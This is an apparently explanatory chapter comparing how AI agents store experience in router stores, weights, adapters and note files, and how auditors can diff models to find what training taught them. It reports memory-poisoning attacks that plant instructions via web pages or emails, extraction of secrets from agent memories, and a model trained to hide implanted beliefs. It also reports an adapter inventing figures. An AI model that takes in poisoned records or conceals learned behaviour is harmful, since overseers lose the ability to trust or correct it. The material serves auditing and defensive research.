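The number λ is the similarity between the input and the stored key, from 0 to 1. Suppose the router scores experts 1 and 2 at 2.0 and 1.9, and the stored scores are 1.6 and 2.4. With a similarity of 0.5, the mixed scores are 1.8 and 2.15, so expert 2 scores higher. With a similarity of 0.1, they are 1.96 and 1.95, so expert 1 still scores higher. If nothing in the store resembles the input, λ is close to zero and the mixed scores are close to the trained router's.

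Lyu and colleagues compared this method with other ways of using the same reference questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on questions pooled from six tests, which cover science, medicine, general knowledge and programming. It also shows the time needed to prepare OLMoE with 1,000 reference questions.

| Method | OLMoE | GPT-OSS | Qwen3 | Preparation (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
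| Original model | 26.82 | 43.27 | 52.93 | none |
| Five similar questions and answers in the context | 20.30 | 38.61 | 54.41 | not given |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA adapters | 27.26 | 43.85 | 56.44 | 1.34 |
| Fine-tuning the routers only | 25.41 | 40.09 | 52.27 | 1.33 |
| kNN-MoE | 27.53 | 43.88 | 53.66 | 0.46 |

kNN-MoE improved all three models by about 0.6 to 0.7 points. It matched LoRA on two of them and did clearly worse on Qwen3. Its gains on OLMoE came mostly from questions whose text the original model found hard to predict, which is where Yoon and colleagues found that routing matters. It depends on having reference questions with known answers that resemble the new ones.

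Lyu and colleagues found that fine-tuning only the routers made every model worse on average, whereas Yoon and colleagues got a small gain with Expert Preference Optimization. The ordinary loss that Lyu and colleagues used never compares alternative routes, which could explain the difference. But the two studies also used different data and tests, and Yoon and colleagues changed only the last router, so other explanations are possible.

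Unlike a trained router, the store adds to the time and memory needed to run the model. On OLMoE with 1,000 reference questions, it raised the time per question from 5.99 to 6.83 seconds and graphics memory from 16.0 to 28.8 gigabytes. A compressed version took 6.21 seconds and used 17.5 gigabytes, with almost the same accuracy.

kNN-MoE makes part of each routing decision traceable. It uses a single stored case per lookup, so a developer can find which case influenced a choice and how strongly, and can delete it. Each case is a list of numbers that no one can read. The basic design doesn't save the source text with each case, so a developer would have to add it to trace a case back to a question. Each layer also does its own lookup, so one token in Qwen3 may draw on 48 different cases. The store covers only the adjustments to routing, so it doesn't explain the trained router's own scores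 or what the chosen experts do.

### What an expert-selection log can show

A developer can log every routing decision as the model runs. For the ticket agent, an entry might record that the token "seat" went to experts 12, 57 and six others in layer 20, and the weight given to each. The log is an accurate record of the route each input took, so the developer can use it to compare the routes of two inputs or check whether a new version of the model sends the same page to different experts.

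The log doesn't show which experience made the route likely. The router's matrix is a sum of updates, and, like the counts in the maze, different histories could have produced the same sum. The updates may have come from ticket bookings, unrelated text or load balancing. The matrix's effect also depends on x, which earlier layers compute with weights that training has changed too. Even a log of every token since release would contain only decisions the router made after it had learned to make them.

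How often a model uses an expert does not reliably show how important that expert is. When He and colleagues removed the least-used quarter of the experts from two models, performance fell by more than 10%. Conversely, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, switched off up to 32 of the experts most widely shared across all kinds of text in Command A+, an open model with 218 billion parameters. Its accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by only about 11 points.

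### Whether "mathematics" experts do mathematics

Logs are easier to read if each expert has a label, such as "mathematics" or "Spanish". *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) reports that such labels fit well. It describes each of the 128 experts in one layer by the words most associated with it, and a language model then names the experts and sorts them into groups. The model placed 20 experts under mathematics and reasoning and 28 under computing. In 19 of the 20 pairs of experts that overlapped most, both experts were in the same group, compared with 12.8% of all pairs. But the language model sorted the experts by their labels alone, and a label based on an expert's most typical words may leave out its other uses.

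*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) broke each model's internal states down into many small features, each of which responds to a recognisable kind of text, and found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert. It then sorted the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's 20 features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in GPT-OSS-20B and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 for 20 random features. A broad subject such as mathematics could fill several clusters, so these averages alone don't rule out experts that specialise in a subject. Individual cases are stronger evidence against subject experts. For example, one expert responded both to instructions in the C programming language and to herbs and spices.

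Lasy and colleagues suggest that such combinations arise because two subjects that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering much. Load balancing may add to the effect. If a batch of training text is mostly about one subject, the router has to spread that subject over many experts to keep them all in use.

In the same study, one language model wrote a description of each expert from its features, and another used the description to judge whether the expert would be active in a given passage. On a scale from 0 to 1, the descriptions scored 0.49 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.60 for OLMoE. Lists of each expert's most frequent tokens scored 0.30 and 0.34, and always answering "active" would score 0.26. Even a detailed description of an expert's many uses therefore leaves much of the routing unexplained.

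Labelling an expert "mathematics" also implies that removing it would harm the model's performance on mathematics more than on other things. Salomone and colleagues tested this by switching experts off. They first chose the 16 experts most associated with each of six kinds of text: mathematics, code, general questions, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. A group passed if removing it did more damage on its own kind of text than removing 16 random experts did, and at most a third as much damage on any other kind.

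Whether the mathematics group passed depended on how the researchers measured the damage. It passed when they measured the probability the model gave to correct solutions, but failed once they allowed for sampling error. It also failed when they measured whether the model solved problems, because accuracy fell by 16 points in mathematics and 11 points on general questions, far above the one-third limit. These accuracy tests used only 25 maths problems and 80 general questions. Only the Arabic group passed under the strict rule.

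The test may have been too coarse to find some real specialists. The researchers appear to have switched off the same 16 expert numbers in every layer, but experts with the same number in different layers are unrelated networks, as *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) points out. A group of true mathematics experts in a few layers could go undetected because the test combined them with unrelated experts in other layers.

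Arabic may have passed because a router can easily recognise its distinct script and vocabulary. The language-adaptation study of OLMoE supports this explanation. In the final layer, languages that shared more tokens had more similar routes, with a rank correlation of −0.56 between shared tokens and the difference in routing. Belonging to the same language family predicted similar routes much less well. Hindi and Marathi, which share about 90% of their tokens, took similar routes, while English and Dutch, which share about 9%, did not. An expert labelled "Hindi" may therefore respond to certain tokens rather than to the language.

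Labels for experts can be more reliable if the developer designs the network for them. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii (2026) built a model with very small experts, each of which can add only one fixed direction to the output. Steering tokens towards an expert labelled temporal raised the probability of time-related words by a median of 321%, and suppressing a geographic expert lowered the probability of geographic words by 23%. In an ordinary model, each expert is a whole network that can do different things with different inputs, so *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) looks for specialisation among the individual neurons inside each expert. One expert can contain neurons for several subjects.

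## Weights and episodic stores compared on the same experience

Weights, adapters and routers can all hold lessons that a developer could have saved as notes instead. The table shows how the two kinds of memory differ.

| | Weights or adapter | Episodic store |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Small changes to many numbers | A readable record of one event |
| Recall | Automatic, on every input | Only when a search finds the record |
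| Learning from one event | Many training steps, often on several rewordings | One write |
| Generalisation | To similar inputs without a lookup, sometimes wrongly | Whatever the model can infer from the retrieved text |
| Date and source | At most a date that the model can recite | Available if the developer saves them with the record |
| Correction | More training, which may disturb other lessons | An edit to the entry |
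| Deletion | Difficult, unless the lesson has its own adapter | Easy for the entry, harder for summaries made from it |
| Transfer to a new model | New training, which may do harm | The same text, usually still useful |

### Five properties of a remembered event

Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that long-lived agents need a counterpart of human episodic memory, which they describe by five properties. Suppose "Quick buy" failed during a booking on 3 March. An episodic memory of the failure would outlast the session (long-term storage), and the agent could answer questions about it and reason from it (explicit reasoning). The agent would need only one failure to form the memory (single-shot learning). The memory would concern that booking, not bookings in general (instance-specific memory), and would include when, where and why the failure happened (contextual relations).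 In people, a skill such as cycling has only long-term storage, while general knowledge has long-term storage and explicit reasoning.

Pink and colleagues rated existing methods for language models on each property:

| Method | Long-term | Explicit | Single-shot | Instance-specific | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text kept in the context | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Retrieval from a text store | yes | yes | unclear | unclear | no |
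| Fine-tuning, including adapters | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Training the model to act as if a text were in its context | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

These ratings describe the methods as developers usually build them. Retrieval gets a "no" for contextual relations because common systems store pieces of text with little information about where they came from, but a developer can add the date and the reason to every note. Fine-tuning gets a "no" for single-shot learning because it needs a set of examples. Software can write them from one event, as TMEM did with question-and-answer pairs, but training takes several passes over them.

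No method has all five properties, so Pink and colleagues propose a combination. The agent would save each new event in an external store, retrieve it when needed, and periodically train its weights on the store's contents. This training would keep the store from growing without limit and let the agent draw general lessons from many events. They leave open when to train and how to avoid overwriting older knowledge.

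### The argument that stored text is only a memo

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, recommend a similar combination but think that developers have relied too heavily on the store. They compare it to a diary, which helps its owner only when consulted. An agent that learns only by taking notes has the same weights after a thousand sessions as at the start, so without its notes it performs as it did on the first day. This is true by definition and leaves open how well the agent performs with its notes, which they address with a mathematical argument.

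Suppose an agent must predict how any two of 100 drugs interact. There are N = 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 pairs, and the agent's store holds the answers for n of them. The model gets a stored pair right by looking it up. For any other pair it has to infer the answer from the examples in its context, and it succeeds with a probability of at most ᾱ. Its overall accuracy is then at most:

(n + (N − n)ᾱ) / N

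To reach a target accuracy T above ᾱ, the store needs at least this many answers:

n ≥ N (T − ᾱ) / (1 − ᾱ)

If ᾱ is 0.4 and the target is 0.9, the agent needs 4,950 × 0.5/0.6 = 4,125 stored pairs. This requirement grows roughly with the square of the number of drugs, because the number of pairs does. A learner that works out the underlying rule needs more examples if the rule is more complicated, but not if there are more drugs.

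The result depends on ᾱ. If the examples in the context let the model answer 90% of new pairs correctly, the model already meets the target and the formula requires no more stored pairs. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover such cases. They expect ᾱ to stay low in specialised fields whose rules were rare or absent in the model's original training, such as recent clinical protocols. Developers would have to measure it in each field.

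Their own worked example shows how much depends on this assumption. The task is to compute (ab + c) mod p, the remainder when ab + c is divided by p, where p is a known prime and c is a secret constant. If p is 101 and the agent sees that a = 7 and b = 8 give 73, then c must be 17, because 7 × 8 + 17 = 73. A learner that already knows the form of the rule therefore needs only one example. But a frozen model that can do the arithmetic or use a calculator would do just as well with a note containing "c = 17". The store needs thousands of entries only if it holds separate answers and the model cannot infer the rule from them.

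The argument also favours training by assuming a learner suited to the rule. Fine-tuning adjusts a language model in small steps and may arrive at something other than the rule. In the earlier experiment with the formula 3x + 5y + 7, three well-chosen examples would determine the constants, but an adapter trained in the ordinary way on 500 examples still got most new cases wrong.

Xu and colleagues report mixed evidence from other researchers. In one comparison, fine-tuning and examples in the context generalised about equally well. In another, agents did better when their reflections on past attempts were trained into their weights, and the advantage was larger on types of question they had not practised. Xu and colleagues ran no experiment themselves, but they describe one that could refute their claim about performance. An agent with fixed weights and one that trains would get the same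 experience and computing budget, then be tested on new combinations of what they had learned. If the agent with fixed weights consistently did as well in some field, the claim would be false in that field.

### The same items in two places

Most comparisons of notes and training change the content along with the place that holds it. Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *Not All Experience Belongs in the Weights*, used the same items for both. Their agents operate a phone by looking at screenshots and tapping the screen. A rule-based program divided each agent's past attempts into four components:

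- A locator gives the position of a control, for example that "City management" in the weather app is at (770, 84).
- A procedure is a run of three consecutive targets, such as tapping "City management", then "Shenzhen", then a third item.
- A state fact is a condition that must hold before an action works. For example, a form must contain the required answer before the agent presses "Submit answer".
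- A lesson pairs an action that failed in some state with one that later succeeded there.

The researchers then put each component into either the context or the weights. For the context, the software compared the current state of the app with the state in which each item arose, and added up to five of the best matches to the model's input at every step. For the weights, the researchers trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter on the items, merged it into the model and ran the agent without notes. They used supervised fine-tuning for every component except lessons, for which they trained the model to prefer the successful action to the failed one.

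Wu and colleagues tested GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, Qwen3-VL-8B and ScaleCUA-7B, three openly available models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model learned from its own attempts. On MobileGym, a simulated phone with 20 apps, it made 20 attempts at each of 122 kinds of task. The models were tested there on 1,106 instances of other tasks, some in apps they had not practised on. They were also tested on 232 instances from AndroidWorld, which uses real apps. The researchers repeated the process with three random seeds, and a program judged whether each attempt succeeded.

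In these paired tests, both versions of an agent attempted the same instances. An instance scored +1 if only the version with trained weights succeeded, −1 if only the version with notes did, and 0 if they had the same result. The route gain is the average of these scores, so a positive value favours the weights. To estimate its margin of error, the researchers resampled the paired differences 10,000 times.

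| Component | MobileGym, average | MobileGym, range over the models | AndroidWorld, range over the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locators | +4.9 | +3.2 to +5.9 | +1.1 to +4.2 |
| Lessons | +1.5 | +0.7 to +2.4 | +0.6 to +3.9 |
| Procedures | −4.2 | −5.0 to −3.2 | −4.5 to −1.3 |
| State facts | −4.1 | −4.7 to −3.2 | −3.6 to −2.0 |

The values are percentage points. For each component, all three models favoured the same destination in both environments, giving 24 consistent results. The 95% interval excluded zero in 19 of them. The result for lessons is the weakest, because the interval included zero in three of its six cases.

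Storing experience in either the weights or the context usually beats having no experience. On MobileGym, locators raised success by 6.7 points in the weights and 1.8 in the context, while procedures raised it by 1.0 in the weights and 5.2 in the context. An experiment that kept the components together would have missed this difference, because one agent gained nearly as much with everything in its weights (7.1 points) as with everything in its context (8.0).

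On MobileGym, the average success rate was 33.2% when each component of the experience went to its better destination, either the context or the weights. The rate was 28.5% with everything in the context, 28.0% with everything in the weights, 24.3% with each component in its worse destination and 19.2% with no experience. The advantage of splitting the components was less consistent on AndroidWorld, where GUI-Owl scored 33.3% with the split and 33.6% with everything in the context.

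The two versions received the same items in different forms. A procedure in the context was a one-line hint shown when it applied, while in training it became a series of screenshots and actions from successful attempts. Some of the difference may therefore come from how well each form suits its content.

The results also bear on the memo argument. On new tasks, notes helped more than training did with procedures, the component that describes how to combine steps. This counts against a general advantage for weights. However, Wu and colleagues did not equalise the amount of computation or select tasks that combined lessons in new ways, so this is not the experiment that Xu and colleagues asked for.

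### Predicting the better destination

Wu and colleagues explain the pattern by two properties that a developer can measure before training. The first is recurrence (r), how often an item comes up in unrelated tasks in the same app. If the agent uses the search field in four out of ten unrelated tasks, the locator for that field has a recurrence of 0.4.

The second is state-conditionality, written κ₀, which measures how much an item depends on the exact state of the app. The researchers compared how often the item's content agreed between nearly identical states (a_E) and between loosely similar ones (a_R):

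κ₀ = 1 − a_R / a_E

If the next step in a procedure is the same in 90% of nearly identical states but only 30% of loosely similar ones, κ₀ is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or about 0.67. κ₀ is near zero for a button that stays in the same place across similar screens.

The researchers then fitted a score that favours the weights when it is positive and the context when it is negative:

s = 11.29 r − 5.73 κ₀ − 1.28

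| Component | Recurrence | State-conditionality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locators | 0.39 | 0.10 | 2.52 |
| Lessons | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| State facts | 0.32 | 0.56 | −0.89 |
| Procedures | 0.05 | 0.66 | −4.45 |

They tested the rule by fitting it to two models and predicting the eight results of the third, holding out each model in turn. The predictions had the right sign in all 24 cases, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because each component had almost the same two values in every model and environment. Someone who remembered only that locators and lessons did better in the weights would also have predicted all 24 signs correctly.

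In a stricter test of the rule, the researchers split the lessons and the state facts into frequently and rarely recurring halves and fixed their predictions before running the agents. Frequently recurring lessons did 2.5 points better in the weights, and rare ones did 1.8 points better in the context. For state facts, the differences were 2.9 and 2.1 points. All 12 results across the three models matched the predictions, whereas a rule based on component names would have got half of them wrong. There is less evidence for state-conditionality, which the researchers could calculate for only 6% of procedures and 15% of lessons on MobileGym because the other items never appeared in suitable pairs of states.

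Recurrence may matter because items that come up often provide more training examples. To test this, the researchers copied the source attempts for procedures eight times before training, so the adapter saw each procedure eight times as often while the notes stayed the same. The route gain rose from −4.2 to −0.8, and for Qwen3-VL it became slightly positive. State facts improved by a similar amount. Raising the learning rate tenfold on the original examples helped by only about one point. Procedures therefore did badly in the weights partly because there were too few training examples, and a developer willing to pay for eight times as much training might choose differently.

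The usefulness of notes depended mostly on when they appeared. When the software chose notes by the task's wording and ignored the app's state, procedures lost 3.9 points and state facts lost 3.4, most of their earlier gains. Similarly, the ticket agent's note about "Quick buy" would be of little use on the payment page.

### Moving experience to another model

Notes also helped models that had not written them. In a separate set of runs with procedures, Qwen3-VL-8B gained 3.6 points from its own notes, 4.8 from those of the larger Qwen3-VL-32B and 3.6 from those of GUI-Owl-8B, a model from another family. Training on the other models' procedures lowered its score, by 1.4 points with examples from Qwen3-VL-32B and 7.5 with examples from GUI-Owl-8B. This is probably because the other models would have acted differently in the same situations, so training on their examples changed behaviour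 that had worked for Qwen3-VL-8B.

A developer who replaces the 8B model with the 32B one could keep the note file, which raised the new model's score by 3.2 points. Training the new model on the old one's procedures lowered its score by 1.4 points. Even training a model on its own procedures taught it little that was new. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 0.9 points from training on all its procedures and 0.6 from training only on its successes on kinds of task it could already do.

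### When a note stops changing the action

Wu and colleagues also measured whether notes still affected an agent after training had put the same items into its weights. At each step where the agent received notes, they ran the model again without them and checked whether it chose a different action, a test they call the readout probe. Before training, notes changed the action in 42% of steps overall. The table shows the percentages by component, and separately for the third of items that recurred least and the third that recurred most.

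| Component | All items, before | All items, after | Least recurrent, before and after | Most recurrent, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locators | 45 | 16 | 30, 22 | 65, 7 |
| Lessons | 48 | 15 | 32, 20 | 69, 8 |
| State facts | 42 | 18 | 30, 22 | 57, 12 |
| Procedures | 33 | 22 | 29, 22 | 38, 22 |

The notes that recurred most often had the strongest effect before training and the weakest afterwards. The simplest explanation is that the model had learned their content and would now choose the same action without them. Adding notes about locators to a model already trained on them raised its success rate by only 0.1 points, while notes about state facts still raised it by 3.5 points.

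Someone who inspects an agent by reading its notes may misjudge what causes its behaviour. The ticket agent's file may still contain "Quick buy fails on this site", and the agent may still avoid the button. But if the developer has since trained the model on the same lesson, the agent may be avoiding the button because of its weights rather than the note. Deleting the note might then change nothing, even though it still describes the behaviour correctly.

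The inspector can test whether the note affects the agent's action by running the agent with and without it, as the probe does. If the action changes, the note matters at that step. If it doesn't, the model may not have used the note, or the note may have supported the action the model would have taken anyway. To tell these cases apart, the inspector needs a note that contradicts what the weights have learned.

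### Outdated weights and new notes

Wu and colleagues created such conflicts with OpenApps, a set of six apps that exists in two versions. They trained agents on the first version and tested them on the second, where some tasks required different steps. The outdated training lowered success by 8.4 points compared with the untrained agent, while up-to-date notes without the training raised it by 3.3 points. Agents with both the training and the notes scored between 2.7 and 12.7 points below those with only the notes, so the notes did not fully offset the outdated training.

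The researchers looked at 520 steps where the two versions of an app called for different actions.

| What the agent did | Rarely recurring items | Frequently recurring items |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the new note | 52% | 43% |
| Followed the old training | 34% | 21% |
| Neither | 14% | 36% |

For frequently recurring items, the agents followed both the new note and the old training less often. The conflict made them more likely to take an action that matched neither. An inspector who knew both the note and the old habit could still fail to predict the agent's action in over a third of these cases. Three-fifths of the steps came from GUI-Owl, so the exact shares may not hold for other models.

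Suppose the railway company repairs "Quick buy" and the developer changes the ticket agent's note to say that it works. The agent may still avoid the button, or press something else entirely, because the lesson has to be corrected everywhere the agent stores it, not just in the note.

### How memories age

Phone tasks mostly test habits, whereas Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Route to Remember*, tested memory for facts about a person, such as an address or a preference. They used HaluMem, a benchmark in which each simulated user has over 100 long sessions with an assistant, and reported results for eight users. Qwen3.5-9B extracted the main facts from every session as short dated statements, which each memory system then handled differently.

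One system put all the extracted statements into the context, up to its limit, and another did the same with the raw conversation. A third searched a store for the five closest statements. To store the experience in weights, Fang and colleagues trained an adapter for each user and updated it after every session. They used the teacher-and-copy training described earlier, with the original model as the teacher. The teacher had recent notes in its context, and the adapter learned from its own answers, which it produced without notes.

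On 1,438 questions asked right after the user supplied the information, the adapter was right 59.9% of the time. Accuracy was 51.9% with the extracted statements in the context, 51.3% with the raw conversation and 47.8% with retrieval. An adapter trained on the same material by ordinary supervised fine-tuning reached 36.9%, so the training method made more difference than the choice between weights and text. The adapter's lead over the extracted statements shrank as model size increased, from 9.4 points at 4 billion parameters to 1.2 at 27 billion.

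Surprisingly, the adapter outperformed its own teacher, the model with notes. Fang and colleagues suggest that training on several rewordings of each fact averaged out extraction errors, and that the adapter did not have to find one statement among hundreds. They did not test these explanations. The rewordings may also help reconcile this result with the phone experiments, because they repeat a fact that came up only once, much as the eight copies repeated procedures.

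The researchers then repeated the questions many sessions later. The last column of the table shows a combined system described below.

| Sessions since the first asking | Number of questions | Weights (%) | Retrieval (%) | Weights checked against text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,438 | 59.9 | 47.8 | 66.1 |
| 20 | 1,052 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 56.2 |
| 40 | 803 | 36.0 | 42.2 | 51.6 |
| 60 | 593 | 33.6 | 42.3 | 50.9 |
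| 80 | 364 | 32.4 | 40.1 | 48.4 |
| 100 | 178 | 32.6 | 36.5 | 43.3 |

The adapter lost 21 points in the first 20 sessions and about 6 in the next 80. Retrieval declined slowly and had overtaken the adapter by 20 sessions, because a search finds an old statement almost as easily as a new one. Systems that kept everything in the context failed abruptly when the relevant session no longer fitted. The raw conversation reached that point by 40 sessions, and the shorter extracted statements at about 60. The later rows cover fewer questions, so part of each change may come from a different mix of questions.

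Forgetting also made the adapter give confident wrong answers more often. The share of invented or incorrect answers rose from 33% to more than 50%, while the share that omitted the answer rose only from 7% to 16%. The adapter still declined questions about things the user had never mentioned, correctly handling 81.7% of them at first and 88.1% after 100 sessions. It learned this from training examples that required a refusal. In a related adapter trained without such examples, accuracy on these questions fell from 88% to between 1% and 3%.

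When the adapter failed to decline a question, it sometimes gave an exact salary or body weight that no conversation had contained, and a different figure when asked again later. Retrieval did better on these questions, at 89.1%, because a model can look through a list of statements and see that none of them mentions a salary, while an adapter provides no such list. On LoCoMo, another test of long conversations, the adapter answered questions about time nearly as well as a model using the extracted statements (61.3% against 61.7%), but nobody can trace a date it recalls to the session it came from.

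### Checking the weights against text

Fang and colleagues first looked for a way to predict when the adapter would be wrong. The similarity between the question and the stored statements did not help. The probability that the adapter gave to a fixed refusal sentence was a good predictor of whether the question had an answer, scoring 0.918 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but it scored only 0.516 for predicting whether the adapter's answer was right.

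The system therefore checks the answers themselves. The model first answers with the adapter, and the system searches the text store once with the question and once with the answer. A verifier compares the answer with the statements found by the second search and labels it supported, conflicting or unsupported. The system keeps supported answers. Otherwise, the original model answers again without the adapter, using the statements from both searches.

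The procedure raised accuracy on new questions from 59.9% to 66.1%, with gains at every age. On questions with no recorded answer, accuracy reached 99.4%, because the verifier found no support for answers the adapter made up. On LoCoMo, overall accuracy rose from 46.9% to 60.4%, and most of that gain also came from unanswerable questions.

The check also lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 66.1% on HaluMem questions that contain a false statement about the user, which the model should correct. Across all ages, the system replaced 3,434 answers, turning 814 wrong answers into right ones and 277 right answers into wrong ones. Fewer than two-thirds of the answers that the verifier accepted as supported were correct. For an auditor using the same check, agreement between weights and notes would therefore be weak evidence that an answer is true.

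### How explicit stores fail

The check relies on the store, and stores have faults too. Fang and colleagues gave the model the benchmark's correct statements in its context, as a best case for stored text, and it still answered only 64.0% of the new questions correctly. Some of the errors came from the scoring rules, but in others the model failed to find or use a statement in its context. A store can also contain contradictory values. Before the researchers merged old values with newer ones, such as a previous address with the current one, 36% of the verifier's verdicts were conflicts, and merging reduced this to about 1%.

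An attacker can also plant false records, for example by hiding instructions in a web page or an email that the agent saves as a memory. Xu and colleagues give a simple model of the risk. If each contact with outside material has a probability p of leaving a harmful record that the agent can later retrieve, the chance of at least one after n contacts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.001, the chance is about 63% after 1,000 contacts. The model assumes the contacts are independent and nobody detects or deletes a bad record, so the chance should be lower in real systems with filters. Xu and colleagues also cite an attack on agent memory that inserted its instructions 98.2% of the time.

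Storing experience in weights does not remove this danger. An attacker has to get material into the training process, which is harder if the developer checks what goes in. But an agent that regularly trains on its own notes can carry a false record into its weights, where nobody can read it and where it may affect more tasks. In a note file, an inspector can at least find the record, and a developer can block or remove it.

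Readable records can also expose private information. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues planted secret strings in agents' memories and tried to extract them through the agents. Condensing the memories to key facts reduced successful extraction by 76% with Gemma 3 12B and by 64% with GPT-4o-mini. The agents still recalled nearly everything they needed to personalise their answers.

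The condensed versions made deletion less reliable. When the researchers deleted only the original record, the information could still be recovered from a summary in about 20% of cases. They eliminated this problem either by purging every stage of the memory system or by replacing the deleted content with a marker throughout. If a developer has also trained an adapter on the record, purging the text store leaves another copy in the adapter's weights.

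## Finding what was learned by comparing the model before and after

If the developer kept a copy of the model from before the training, an auditor can compare the two versions to try to infer what the agent learned, since nobody can read this directly from the weights. Researchers call this model diffing. Some methods need only the two models' answers, while others need their output probabilities, internal activations or weights.

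### Comparing answers

The auditor sends the same prompts to the original and trained models, and another language model reads the pairs of answers and describes how they differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tried this on a version of Qwen trained to give harmful advice. The comparison identified the harmful advice and showed that the trained model gave much shorter answers and made more factual errors.

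The same method failed on a version of Gemma trained to assume that the user was a woman. It found only that the answers had become shorter and less detailed and sometimes broke down. A more elaborate method, which used sparse autoencoders to split internal states into small recognisable features, also found real differences between the two Gemma models but missed the assumption.

An auditor can find a learned behaviour in a model's answers only if some prompt brings it out. An auditor who never shows the ticket agent a refund page can't see what it learned to do there. Rare behaviour is also hard to catch. If training raises the chance of an action from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 1,000, a few hundred answers will probably not include it.

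### Comparing output probabilities

Small changes are easier to see in the scores behind the answers. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities, just as it does for the experts in a router. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare these logits on ordinary text that has nothing to do with the training. For a token v and a context x, they calculate:

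Δᵛ(x) = ℓᵛ_trained(x) − ℓᵛ_base(x)

Here ℓᵛ is the token's logit, so Δᵛ is positive if training raised it. The auditor needs no idea of what the model learned and follows the same steps each time:

1. Take about 1,000 web texts and the first 30 tokens of each, which gives 30,000 contexts.
2. Run both models on every context and calculate Δᵛ for the whole vocabulary.
3. In each context, list the 100 tokens with the largest increases.
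4. Count how often each token appears on these lists, and keep the 100 most frequent.

One test model had learned false facts about baking cakes. Its training had raised the logit for "cake" in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts taken from ordinary web text, by 2.94 on average. An increase of that size makes a token about 19 times as likely relative to a token whose logit has not changed. If "cake" had a one-in-a-million chance of coming next in a football report, that chance would rise to about 19 in a million. The model would still almost never write the word there, so its answers would look normal.

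Counting matters because many tokens' logits change slightly by chance. The logit for "Applied" rose in 20,179 contexts, but by only 0.67 on average. Kocher and colleagues also tried ranking tokens by average or median change, but the results were too noisy to use.

The hardest test of Diff Mining used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer. (A reward model is a network that scores answers during training.) The model's developers had implanted the beliefs and then trained the model to hide them. A single pass of Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. For example, "chocolate" was eighth on the list, and one of the beliefs was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. "Kotlin", a programming language, was fifth, and another belief concerned code in it.

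These tokens are leads for an auditor to follow up. The researchers already had the list of beliefs when they matched "chocolate" to a belief about recipes. An auditor without that list would have to guess why the word mattered, and the same ranking also included "for", "in", "to" and several digits. The tokens also depend on the text used. Multilingual text produced words for colours, which pointed to a belief about colour words in Spanish answers, and maths problems produced "odds", which pointed to a belief about how to write probabilities.

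Diff Mining needs the output scores of both models, and the models must divide text into the same tokens. Log-probabilities work as well as logits, because within one context the two differ by the same amount for every token, which leaves the ranking unchanged. But many commercial services return scores for only a few top tokens, and "cake" would not be among them in a football report.

### Separating several lessons

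A single ranking mixes together everything the model learned. To separate the lessons, Kocher and colleagues use non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which looks for tokens that rise together in the same contexts. They put the increases into a matrix M with one row per context and one column per token, and set everything outside each row's top 100 to zero. NMF then approximates M as a product of two smaller matrices that contain no negative numbers:

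M ≈ WH

Each row of H is a topic, which gives a weight to every token. Each row of W gives the amount of every topic in one context. Suppose the tokens are "cake", "baking", "script" and "code", and three contexts have the increases (2, 2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 3, 3) and (2, 2, 3, 3). Two topics, baking (1, 1, 0, 0) and coding (0, 0, 1, 1), reproduce all three rows. The first context contains 2 of the baking topic, the second contains 3 of the coding topic, and the third contains both in the same amounts. Because no entry is negative, topics can't cancel each other, which makes them easier to interpret.

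The researchers tested this on a model that had learned false facts about both baking and comments in Python code, and set NMF to find five topics. Two of the topics matched these subjects. One consisted of words about baking, in English and Chinese, and the other was mostly about code but included "Cake". The remaining three reflected the form of the text. One contained fragments of words in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents, and two grouped tokens by their endings or capitalisation. The auditor has to choose the number of topics without knowing how many subjects the false facts cover.

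### Turning the differences into sentences

The same scores can also produce readable text. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, let the trained model write while exaggerating its difference from the base model. At each step, they choose the next token with a probability proportional to:

p_trained^(1+β) / p_base^β

Suppose the trained model gives "cake" a probability of 0.05 and the base model gives it 0.005, while both give "the" 0.4. With β = 1, "cake" scores 0.05²/0.005 = 0.5 and "the" scores 0.4²/0.4 = 0.4, so "cake" becomes the more likely choice. To avoid nonsense, the method considers only tokens whose probability under the trained model is at least a tenth of that of the model's most likely token.

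The researchers leave out the usual conversation markers and start the text with nothing or with a single word such as "The" or "In". In the base model, no continuation of such a vague opening is much more likely than the others, so the effect of the training stands out. They generate 50 texts, and a language model summarises what the texts have in common.

The test covered 20 models, made by teaching each of five sets of false facts to four base models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. For 16 of the 20, the summary contained at least two exact details, such as a drug's name or a vote count. The largest model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, needed exaggeration to score well. It averaged 1.82 on a scale from 1 to 5 without exaggeration and 4.36 at the best settings.

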